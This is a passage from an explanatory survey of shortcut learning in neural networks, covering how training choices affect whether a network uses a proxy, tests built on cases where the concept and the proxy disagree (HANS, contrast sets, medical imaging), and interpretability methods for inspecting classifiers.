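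Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured handwritten digits and found, as expected, that the networks learned the colour early and the digit later. In their theoretical analysis, adjusting the weights after small batches favours the intended feature, while using the whole training set for every adjustment favours the proxy. Smaller batches also reduced reliance on colour in their experiments. These results need not contradict the theorem, because the two concern different situations. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume very large batches, which average out most of the randomness that Li and colleagues credit with helping the intended feature, and they study an earlier stage of training. Li and colleagues assume that separate parts of the network for each feature already exist. Neither theory covers the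 networks that people use in practice, but together they suggest that batch size can affect which rule a network learns.

### How pretraining changes the preference

Most developers now start with a *pretrained* network, one already trained on a huge general dataset, rather than with random weights. They then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on their own examples. Pretraining can change which rule the network learns from those examples.

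Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They built 20 tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with one of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". In each task, a rule based on either feature fit all the training sentences. After fine-tuning a model on these sentences, they tested it on sentences where the two rules disagreed. The test sentences followed different patterns from the training sentences, so the model could not succeed by recognising a template. A score of 1 meant that the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always followed the surface rule.

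The researchers compared the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, with 12 versions they pretrained themselves on between 1 million and 1 billion words. The versions with little pretraining mostly followed the surface rule, even though they could learn the grammatical rule in separate tasks where only that rule fit the training examples. The public version followed the grammatical rule fairly regularly. In some runs, the researchers also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with sentences where the two rules gave different labels. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these to switch to the grammatical rule. Models learned about grammar early in pretraining, but they needed far more text before they tended to use it when an easier rule also fit the examples.

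Pretraining on trillions of words has not solved the problem for language models, according to Li and colleagues, who cite 2024 research in which large language models still exploited shortcuts specific to particular data sets. Pretraining made BiT much more accurate than ResNet50 on every kind of distorted image in the table, but its copies still disagreed with one another, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than the copies of ResNet50 did. Pretraining can also introduce differences between copies. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and found that the seed affected how much the fine-tuned models relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

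The direction of the change probably depends on what the pretraining data reward. Predicting the next or a missing word in billions of sentences rewards attention to grammar. Training on a general collection of photographs less clearly rewards attention to birds over lakes, since gulls mostly appear near water. Developers can now also describe the category they want to a pretrained model in words. The description gives the model information that the labels leave out, but developers still have to check whether its classifications depend on the bird.

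### How architecture changes the preference

The design of the network also matters. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, compared three kinds of image classifier, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet50, slides small filters across the image and combines what they detect into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other, usually with *positional encodings*, numbers that record where each patch came from. The researchers added cues to the training images, with positions and brightness that correlated with the label, and tested the classifiers on images with and without the cues.

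Convolutional networks trained at low learning rates were the least likely to rely on the cues alone. Vision transformers, especially those without positional encodings, made almost no use of the images' real content when the cues were present. This may be because a transformer without positional encodings can still detect an unusually bright patch but has little information to identify a shape.

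Convolutional networks can also learn proxy rules. Hermann and colleagues list several studies in which convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. The comparison by Suhail and colleagues is also short and uses artificial cues, and its ranking might change with different training settings, given the effect of learning rate. A developer choosing between the two designs for a bird classifier would learn more by training both and testing them on gulls in forests.

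## Testing on cases where the concept and the proxy disagree

A single disagreeing case, such as a gull in a forest, proves little about which rule a network uses. The network might get it wrong because the picture is hard to make out, or get it right for a reason unrelated to either rule. Developers need enough disagreeing cases that chance can't explain the score, and those cases should otherwise be as similar to ordinary ones as possible.

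### Building the test

The procedure has four steps.

1. Name the rival rule, precisely enough to work out its verdict on any input. "The network uses context" is too vague to test. "The network answers 'waterbird' whenever most of the background is water" predicts a label for every image.
2. Hold the concept fixed and vary the proxy. Paste the same gull onto a lake and then onto a forest. The right label stays the same, so the verdict should too.
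3. Hold the proxy fixed and vary the concept. Keep the forest and replace the gull with a woodpecker. Now the verdict should change.
4. Score each combination of concept and proxy separately. For birds and backgrounds there are four.

The second step is not enough alone, because a network that labels everything "waterbird" would pass it. The third step catches that network.

Editing can also cause errors. A cut-out gull may have a visible outline, and the network may misclassify the image because of the outline rather than the forest. To check, developers can paste the gull onto a different lake. If accuracy falls as much there as in the forest, the editing is probably the cause. Some cases can't be edited. For example, developers can't give a patient a different mutation, so they have to sort existing cases into the same groups and compare them.

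### How many cases are enough

Suppose a classifier's verdict goes with the concept on $k$ of $n$ disagreeing cases. The estimated rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If a classifier follows the concept in 140 of 200 cases, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 76%. This is clearly better than guessing between two labels but worse than always following the concept. With only 56 cases, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, the interval around 70% would run from about 58% to 82%.

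The score on disagreeing cases means more beside the score on agreeing ones, since the classifier may simply find all the images hard. If it gets 190 of 200 agreeing cases right, the drop is 25 percentage points. The uncertainty in the drop combines the uncertainty in both scores:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

The true drop is probably between 18 and 32 points. If the same birds appear on both backgrounds, developers can also count the birds whose classification changes, which usually gives a more precise estimate.

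The first formula breaks down when a classifier makes no mistakes, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The calculation for a sample that contains no disagreeing cases works here too, with the failure rate $f$ in place of the share of such cases. For 300 cases and a 5% chance of a clean record,

$$(1-f)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

A classifier that passes all 300 may therefore still fail on up to about 1% of such cases. The limit is about $3/n$ for $n$ test cases, so showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a mistake.

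These calculations assume that the cases are independent random draws from the population that matters. Three hundred crops of one photograph are not independent, and should count as closer to one case than to 300. The intervals also account only for random sampling error, not for differences between pasted gulls and gulls that actually flew into a forest.

### HANS and the overlap rule

An early test of this kind concerned sentence inference, the premise-and-hypothesis task in SNLI and MultiNLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "it follows" whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. The MultiNLI training set had 2,158 examples that supported this rule and only 261 that contradicted it. The rule gives the correct answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge".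 It gives the same answer, now incorrect, when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

They also named two narrower rules. The first is that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced." The second is that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept."

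Their test set, HANS, has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The rival rules give the right answer on half of the templates and the wrong answer on the other half. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that made nearly any combination plausible, so that a model could not succeed by judging which event was likelier. They also used only verbs that the training data contained at least 50 times in each relevant construction. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test after training on that data set. On HANS it scored as follows:

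| Rival rule | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| Complete phrase or clause | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50% in every cell. The six figures average 55%, so anyone who looked only at the average would have thought BERT was guessing. Three older kinds of network scored between 1% and 11% in the right-hand column.

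The sentences were harder than usual for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. But they did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why nearly all of BERT's errors were on pairs where the hypothesis didn't follow.

BERT seems to have learned a mixture, with something like the overlap rule as the default and exceptions for certain constructions. The overlap rule alone would have scored 0% on every template in the right-hand column. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, but 39% on sentences like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not imply that the presidents saw the tourists. It also got about half the answers right for clauses that began with words like "if" or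 "unless", but none for the main clauses of similar sentences. With 1,000 examples per template, these differences are too large to be chance. The 16% averages are less reliable because each covers only five templates, and different templates could have given quite different figures.

### Contrast sets

McCoy and colleagues wrote new sentences from templates. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited existing test examples by hand in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Each edit changes the right answer but leaves most of the example alone, including any proxies in it. One example pairs photographs of dogs with a true statement that two similarly coloured dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes the statement false. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*.

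People who knew the data sets well, often their creators, did this for ten of them. Most edits took one to three minutes. The editors did not check their changes against a model as they went, because that would have tailored the test to one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues then measured accuracy on the edited examples and *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model got the original and every edited version right. Three of the ten tasks show how much results varied:

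| Task | Originals | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Is a statement true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Consistency will be lower than accuracy because one mistake makes the whole set count as wrong, so the low values in the last two rows are less alarming than they look. The photograph sets contain about three versions on average. If the model's mistakes had been independent, it would have got a little under 30% of those sets entirely right, which is about what happened.

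The sets for phrases have only two versions each, so unrelated mistakes would have produced a consistency of about 30%. The actual figure was 17.3%, which means that the parser tended to get one sentence right and its partner wrong. The last phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser usually gave both versions the same answer, apparently using the words before the phrase and ignoring the phrase itself. The low consistency suggests a fixed preference, whereas an accuracy near 50% could also have come from guessing.

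Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the data sets, with nobody answering questions they had written. Their accuracy on film reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. On a reading test called Quoref, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1, so the model's score probably fell partly because the questions were harder.

### Shape against texture

The best-known images where the concept and the proxy disagree have the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of them with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People and networks then sorted the combined images into 16 categories.

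Among the answers that matched one of the two cues, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. ResNet50's share rose to 81% after training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so its design did not prevent it from using shape. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

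For several years, researchers commonly cited this as evidence that convolutional networks classify by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that conclusion and find three faults in the test. The "texture" contained colours and recognisable parts of objects. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more texture than shape in the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

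There is independent evidence for the second fault. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background of the test images raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that many of the combined images do not show either cue clearly. A network's strange answer to such an image may only be a result of the image being unclear.

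Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of making two cues compete. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted the shapes of smaller parts by using a 6-by-6 grid. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that kept edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures, and each person saw only one version of each picture. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

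| What was suppressed | People | ResNet50, basic training | ResNet50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Shape of parts | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 relies mainly on the shapes of parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. When they disrupted the parts, CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, kept 76% of its accuracy, much like people.

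However, Burgert and colleagues found that the texture filter removed only about half of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid removed more than four fifths of the shape information. This difference could account for some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

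Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" and "shape" mean. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a texture, although every bottle in it has a shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same information the shape of parts. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends on small-scale detail more than people do. The experiments also measure different things. When cues conflict, one may determine the network's answer because it is conspicuous, even if the network could classify images well without it.

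### Predicting tumour biomarkers from tissue images

A case from medicine shows how to run such a test when nobody can edit the examples. Pathologists use a microscope to examine thin slices of tumour that have been stained to make the cells visible. They usually need a separate molecular test to learn whether the tumour has a particular *biomarker*, such as a mutation in a gene. Several groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from images of the slices alone, which would be faster and cheaper.

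In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined whether such networks detect the biomarker itself. They used data from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. They first measured which biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude one another, and found many such links. In bowel cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A network could therefore predict BRAF mutations by learning what tumours with MSI look like.

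To detect this, Dawood and colleagues trained networks in the usual way and then split the patients by the linked biomarker. If every patient in a group has MSI, then signs of MSI cannot help to tell which of them have a BRAF mutation. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 60% of patients with the mutation have MSI, compared with 10% of patients without it, and that a network detects MSI perfectly and nothing else. Comparing random pairs of patients with and without the mutation, and counting ties as half, gives an AUC for BRAF of

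$$0.6 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9) = 0.75$$

Among patients with MSI, every score is the same, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The same is true among patients without MSI.

The performance of real networks fell substantially, though not this completely, when Dawood and colleagues split patients by BRAF status to test predictions of MSI. They saw a similar pattern when they split patients by MSI status to test predictions of BRAF. They also split patients by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look, and by the total number of mutations. The replies to reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026) give figures for two models predicting mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer, one that predicted a single biomarker and one that predicted several at once.

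| Model | Source of the test patients | AUC, all patients | AUC, high-grade tumours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One biomarker | Same collection as training | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Several biomarkers | Same collection as training | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| One biomarker | Different collection | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers | Different collection | 0.74 | 0.60 |

In the first collection, both models kept most of their advantage over guessing when grade could no longer help much. They had evidently learned more than grade, though what else they learned might include other proxies. In the second collection, where grade and TP53 mutations are linked differently, the first model's small advantage almost disappeared.

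A classifier's score can fall within a subgroup for reasons other than reliance on a proxy. High-grade tumours may be harder to tell apart, in which case even a perfect detector of TP53's visible effects would do worse on them. Subgroups are also smaller, so their scores are less certain. Dawood and colleagues recommend planning studies with enough patients in each subgroup and reporting a confidence interval for each one. They also used permutation tests, which compare a result with those from randomly shuffled data.

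One reviewer asked whether the problem was limited to the two kinds of network in the original study. Dawood and colleagues then added models based on TITAN, a network pretrained on 330,000 tissue slides with their pathology reports, and found the same pattern. The TP53 figures come from these TITAN-based models.

They also warn against relying on a test at another hospital. If grade and the biomarker are linked the same way there, a network that uses grade will pass. Its score can even rise if the link is stronger at the new hospital.

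Using grade is not clearly a mistake, because it is evidence about a tumour's mutations, and a doctor without a molecular test would be right to consider it. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for some predictions, the networks scored just over 80% and grade alone scored about 75%. A network that relied on grade might still help a hospital decide which patients to send for molecular testing first. It would add little for a pathologist who had already recorded the grade, and it would become less accurate where the link between grade and mutations was weaker.

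Patients with MSI often respond to drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour, while doctors treat a common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the protein it produces. A network that confuses MSI with this mutation could lead doctors to choose the wrong drug, even if its overall AUC is high. Dawood and colleagues therefore think current networks can support triage or other decisions, with caution, but should not replace molecular tests.

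### Recognising the machine

Sometimes the proxy has no medical value. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and builds a picture from the sound waves the tissue gives off. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied images of 295 people, taken on two machines of the same model. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease. A network could identify which machine took an image, with an AUC of 1.0, even after the researchers corrected the images for known differences.

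They then trained networks to detect the disease on training sets in which the machine and the disease were correlated to different degrees. If half the people are ill and each machine takes half the images, a correlation of 0.5 means that guessing from the machine alone would be right 75% of the time. A network trained at this correlation did well on test sets where the correlation was the same or stronger, but its AUC fell steadily as the researchers weakened the correlation and then reversed it. A network trained without the correlation performed about equally well on all the test sets. Bias was already noticeable at a correlation of 0.25.

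The disease, detected with an AUC of about 0.77, was much harder to detect than the machine, which probably made the classifier more likely to rely on the proxy. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart. The problem also occurs with other techniques. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) reports that all 20 pretrained pathology networks in its tests were sensitive, to varying degrees, to features such as the laboratory's procedures or the scanner.

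### When a classifier passes

Passing a test on cases where the concept and the proxy disagree is good evidence against the proxy rule the test was built to catch, at least on cases like those in the test. McCoy and colleagues found that this evidence can be narrow. They retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples that used the same templates as HANS but none of the same sentences, and BERT then got nearly everything in HANS right.

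BERT was also tested, before and after the extra training, on comparisons from another data set in which the hypothesis again reuses the premise's words. For instance, "the cat is not nastier than the dog" does not imply "the dog is not nastier than the cat." On short examples where the overlap rule is wrong, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%, but on long ones it raised accuracy only from 26% to 33%. BERT had stopped using the overlap rule on the HANS templates, but on long comparisons it still mostly gave the answers the rule would give.

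Retraining can also replace one proxy with another. In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training, including passive sentences from which the hypothesis did follow. In all the passive examples that remained, the hypothesis did not follow. BERT had previously got the omitted kind right every time, but after this training it scored 0% on them, probably because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

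Gardner and colleagues accept a similar limit on contrast sets. A contrast set can show that a model's boundary between answers is in the wrong place, but not that it is correct, because nobody can label every possible variation on an example.

A larger test of the same design would not detect a proxy that nobody has listed. In Waterbirds, the cut-out birds keep everything from their original photographs except the background. If photographers had mostly taken pictures of waterbirds in bright light, the birds' feathers would still look brightly lit against a forest background. A network that relied on the lighting could pass all four steps with a perfect score. To expose it, somebody would have to think of lighting as a possible proxy and then test the network on pictures of waterbirds in dull light.

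## Inspecting the classifier to find the rule it uses

Researchers also examine the trained network itself, hoping to find out what it responds to without first guessing the proxy. Unlike Pfungst, who could only watch the horse from outside, they can record every number the network computes, change any of them, and see the effect on its classification. The main difficulty is interpreting these numbers.

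### Heatmaps

The most common method, *feature attribution*, gives each part of an input a score for its influence on the verdict. For an image, these scores form a heatmap. In the simplest version, if $S$ is the network's score for "waterbird" and $x_i$ is the brightness of one pixel, the pixel's attribution is

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. A variant called SmoothGrad averages this over many noisy copies of the image. Other methods cover part of the image and record how much the score falls. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the final score and divides it among the units in the layer below according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels.

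Each heatmap covers only one image, and nobody can study thousands of them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group similar heatmaps into clusters, which they then inspected. In some clusters of horse pictures, the classifier had responded to a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits confirmed that the classifier was using the tag as a proxy, which few people would have thought to list before seeing the clusters.

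The tag was easy to spot because it was small and far from the horse. A heatmap shows where a network finds its evidence, but not what the evidence is. A bird classifier's heatmaps would highlight the bird whether the classifier relied on bright light on the feathers or on the shape of the bill. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* includes heatmaps from the Dartmouth Health study for a model that predicted patients' taste for refried beans from knee X-rays. The highlighted areas varied from image to image and ranged over the whole X-ray, which gives little idea of what the model had picked up.

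### Concept directions and probes

Other methods analyze a network's inner layers. For each image, a layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, that define a point in a high-dimensional space. Networks often seem to represent a property as a direction in this space, so images with more of the property lie further along it.

A method called TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether such a direction affects a verdict. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects some pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and trains a simple classifier to separate their activations. This gives a direction $v$ that points towards stripes. For each zebra picture, the user then works out whether moving its activations $h(x)$ slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score $S$. The result is the share of the $n$ zebra pictures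 for which it would:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{x : \nabla S(h(x)) \cdot v > 0\}$$

This tells the user what the evidence is, and not just where it is, but only for concepts the user thought to test.

A *probe* is the same kind of simple classifier, trained to read some property from the activations. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and classifies the property as present if the result is positive. Probes can also learn proxy rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a probe for politicians may instead detect politics, or people in general, unless its training examples rule this out. The training examples therefore have to include cases where a likely proxy is present but the property is not, or the reverse. Researchers who look for a model's representation of truth face the same problem.

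### Information a network contains and information it uses

Even an accurate probe shows only that a network's activations contain information about a property, which the network may not use. For example, a probe could probably tell bright photographs from dark ones using a bird classifier's activations, even if brightness never affected the classifications. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to alter that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

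Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) inspected Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its training data did not include the board or the rules. They trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations, and the best had an error rate of 1.7%. They then altered the activations so that a black disc registered as white. The model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using the board state that the probes had found.

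Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to remove a proxy from networks that classify skin lesions. In their training images, 47% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The image network ResNet18 correctly classified 57% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 37% when the researchers inserted one. They then disconnected from the output any units in the last inner layer whose heatmaps fell mostly on the patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%.

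Some of the remaining units responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others, so cutting them would have removed useful evidence too. Le and colleagues also chose which units to cut from their heatmaps, and may have missed some. Even a perfect choice might not have helped much if several groups of units carried the same information, because the network could still have used the groups that remained.

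Retraining only the connections from this layer to the output, on images balanced across all the groups, raised accuracy to 51%, or to 56% with the patch units also removed. The retraining didn't change the layer's activations, so a probe on that layer would have detected the patch equally well before and after, even though the network relied on the patch less after retraining.

### When nobody suspects the proxy

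Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag without looking for it, but one success does not show how often such methods work. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested these methods on networks whose proxies they had planted. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images for one category.

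They first checked that the networks had learned the proxy. They added the proxy to images that lacked it and that a network had put in another category, then measured how often the network switched to the proxy's category. A network counted as relying on the proxy if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every proxy.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag and the stripes when the image contained them, but they did not reliably reveal the blur. They also highlighted tags that did not affect the classification. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of dog pictures with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the simplest gradient method, the average similarity was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal ones, so a person could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the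 network relied on it.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, as a user who suspected nothing would, the results for the two kinds of network were too similar to tell apart.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw only the classifier's verdicts, while others also saw heatmaps, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced each verdict. The researchers warned half the groups about possible proxies. The table gives the median answers.

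| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Proxy, no warning | Proxy, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the classifier that used a proxy. Without a warning, the explanations still helped somewhat, since people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated that classifier a point lower than the normal one. But their median rating of 3 meant they were undecided, and a company could easily have gone ahead with the classifier.

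Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity scores. In their toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure Adebayo and colleagues used for known proxies. They proposed training a second classifier to tell, from an explanation alone, whether the network behind it relied on a proxy. For each of three proxies, they used simple computer-drawn shapes to train 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

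For a small square in the corner of the picture, the second classifier was right 80% of the time with heatmaps and 89% of the time with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. Heatmaps often revealed the proxy even for pictures without the square, if those pictures belonged to the category the square went with. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain evidence, which people cannot see, that a network uses a proxy. This answers Adebayo and colleagues less fully than it seems to, because the second classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same proxy, and a developer facing an unknown proxy has no such collection.

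### Describing the evidence in words

More recent tools are designed to make the evidence easier for people to notice. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents one that produces a short list of sounds. It divides a recording into pieces a tenth of a second long and silences different combinations of them to find which pieces matter most to the classifier's decision. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining sound in words. A language model extracts the descriptions that recur across 30 recordings per category, and the tool discards any that fewer than three of the six models support.

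Bolaños and colleagues tested the tool on classifiers trained with five natural proxies, such as laughter in recordings of applause. Four of the classifiers did significantly worse on recordings without the proxy, so they had evidently learned to use it. The classifier for liquids dropped the most, from 85% to 58%, on recordings without a woman speaking. The tool listed "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking" for three of these four classifiers. For the fourth, which used wind to detect birds, it listed only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned to use its proxy, a clock in recordings of dogs, and the tool correctly did not list clocks.

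The lists also contained some odd entries, such as "explosion" and "beep" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. The researchers think the audio-language models mistook dense clapping for an explosion and abruptly cut-off music for a beep. An auditor would have to listen to the recordings to sort out such cases, but wouldn't need to suspect anything beforehand. This is an advance on the heatmaps in the 2022 study, though five proxies and one negative case are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms reliably.

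Another difficulty is that a network may use different proxies in different images. If half the malignant lesions have a ruler on the left and half have surgical ink on the right, an average heatmap will show two faint areas and hide the fact that they belong to different groups of images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address this by comparing heatmaps from three networks:

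1. The network under audit.
2. A reference network, trained for the same task on data where the suspected proxy is roughly balanced.
3. A network trained to predict the proxy itself.

They divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by how strongly each network's heatmap highlights them. Call the three rankings $u$, $w$ and $v$. Then they remove from $u$ and $v$ whatever $w$ can predict, and correlate the remainders:

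$$\rho = \text{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$$

A high value means that the audited network and the proxy detector favour the same regions more than the task explains. Achara and colleagues compute this value for each image, make a similar comparison for regions relevant to the task, and group images with similar patterns. On five datasets, including Waterbirds and chest X-rays, the groups had different error rates, so an auditor could start with the group that had the highest. Changing the network's internal activations to suppress the proxy regions and amplify the task regions generally made its accuracy more even across types of image.

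The method cannot discover unknown proxies, because training the other two networks requires labels for the suspected proxy. Its maps can also be misread, since a square can stand out when both networks ranked it unusually high or when both ranked it unusually low.

### Two networks and a titanium alloy

An inspection is easier to interpret in fields where people know which evidence a network should use. X-rays passing through a metal scatter off its crystals and form bright spots or rings called Bragg reflections, whose positions and brightness depend on how the atoms are arranged. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University trained networks to use these patterns to estimate how much of a titanium alloy was in each of two crystalline forms, alpha and beta. Their study appeared in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, and Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately,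 study indicates* summarises it.

Redad Mehdi and colleagues compared two networks, one first trained on ImageNet's ordinary photographs and the other trained on those photographs and then on simulated diffraction patterns. The group had already been using simulated patterns for this alloy, as Yue, Mehdi and colleagues describe in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*. The researchers then fine-tuned both networks on the same 250 experimental patterns, and both were accurate in ordinary tests. But attention maps, a kind of heatmap, and robustness tests showed that the first network used background texture and pixel noise, while the second used the Bragg reflections.

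This evidence is stronger than a heatmap alone because the maps and the robustness tests agreed. The simulated patterns probably helped because they let the second network learn the reflections before it was exposed to the backgrounds of real experiments. Comparing two networks can't rule out that chance differences in training also contributed. The problem may be common in the field. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) argues that models can pick out good materials for the wrong reasons.

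We can find that a network attends to the Bragg reflections without learning how it uses them. It could apply something like the physical relation between their brightness and the amount of each crystal form, or a collection of rough rules that work for the 250 patterns.

### A circuit and a bag of heuristics

Researchers have sometimes worked out a model's whole calculation. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model trained only on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. The model soon memorised its training examples but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

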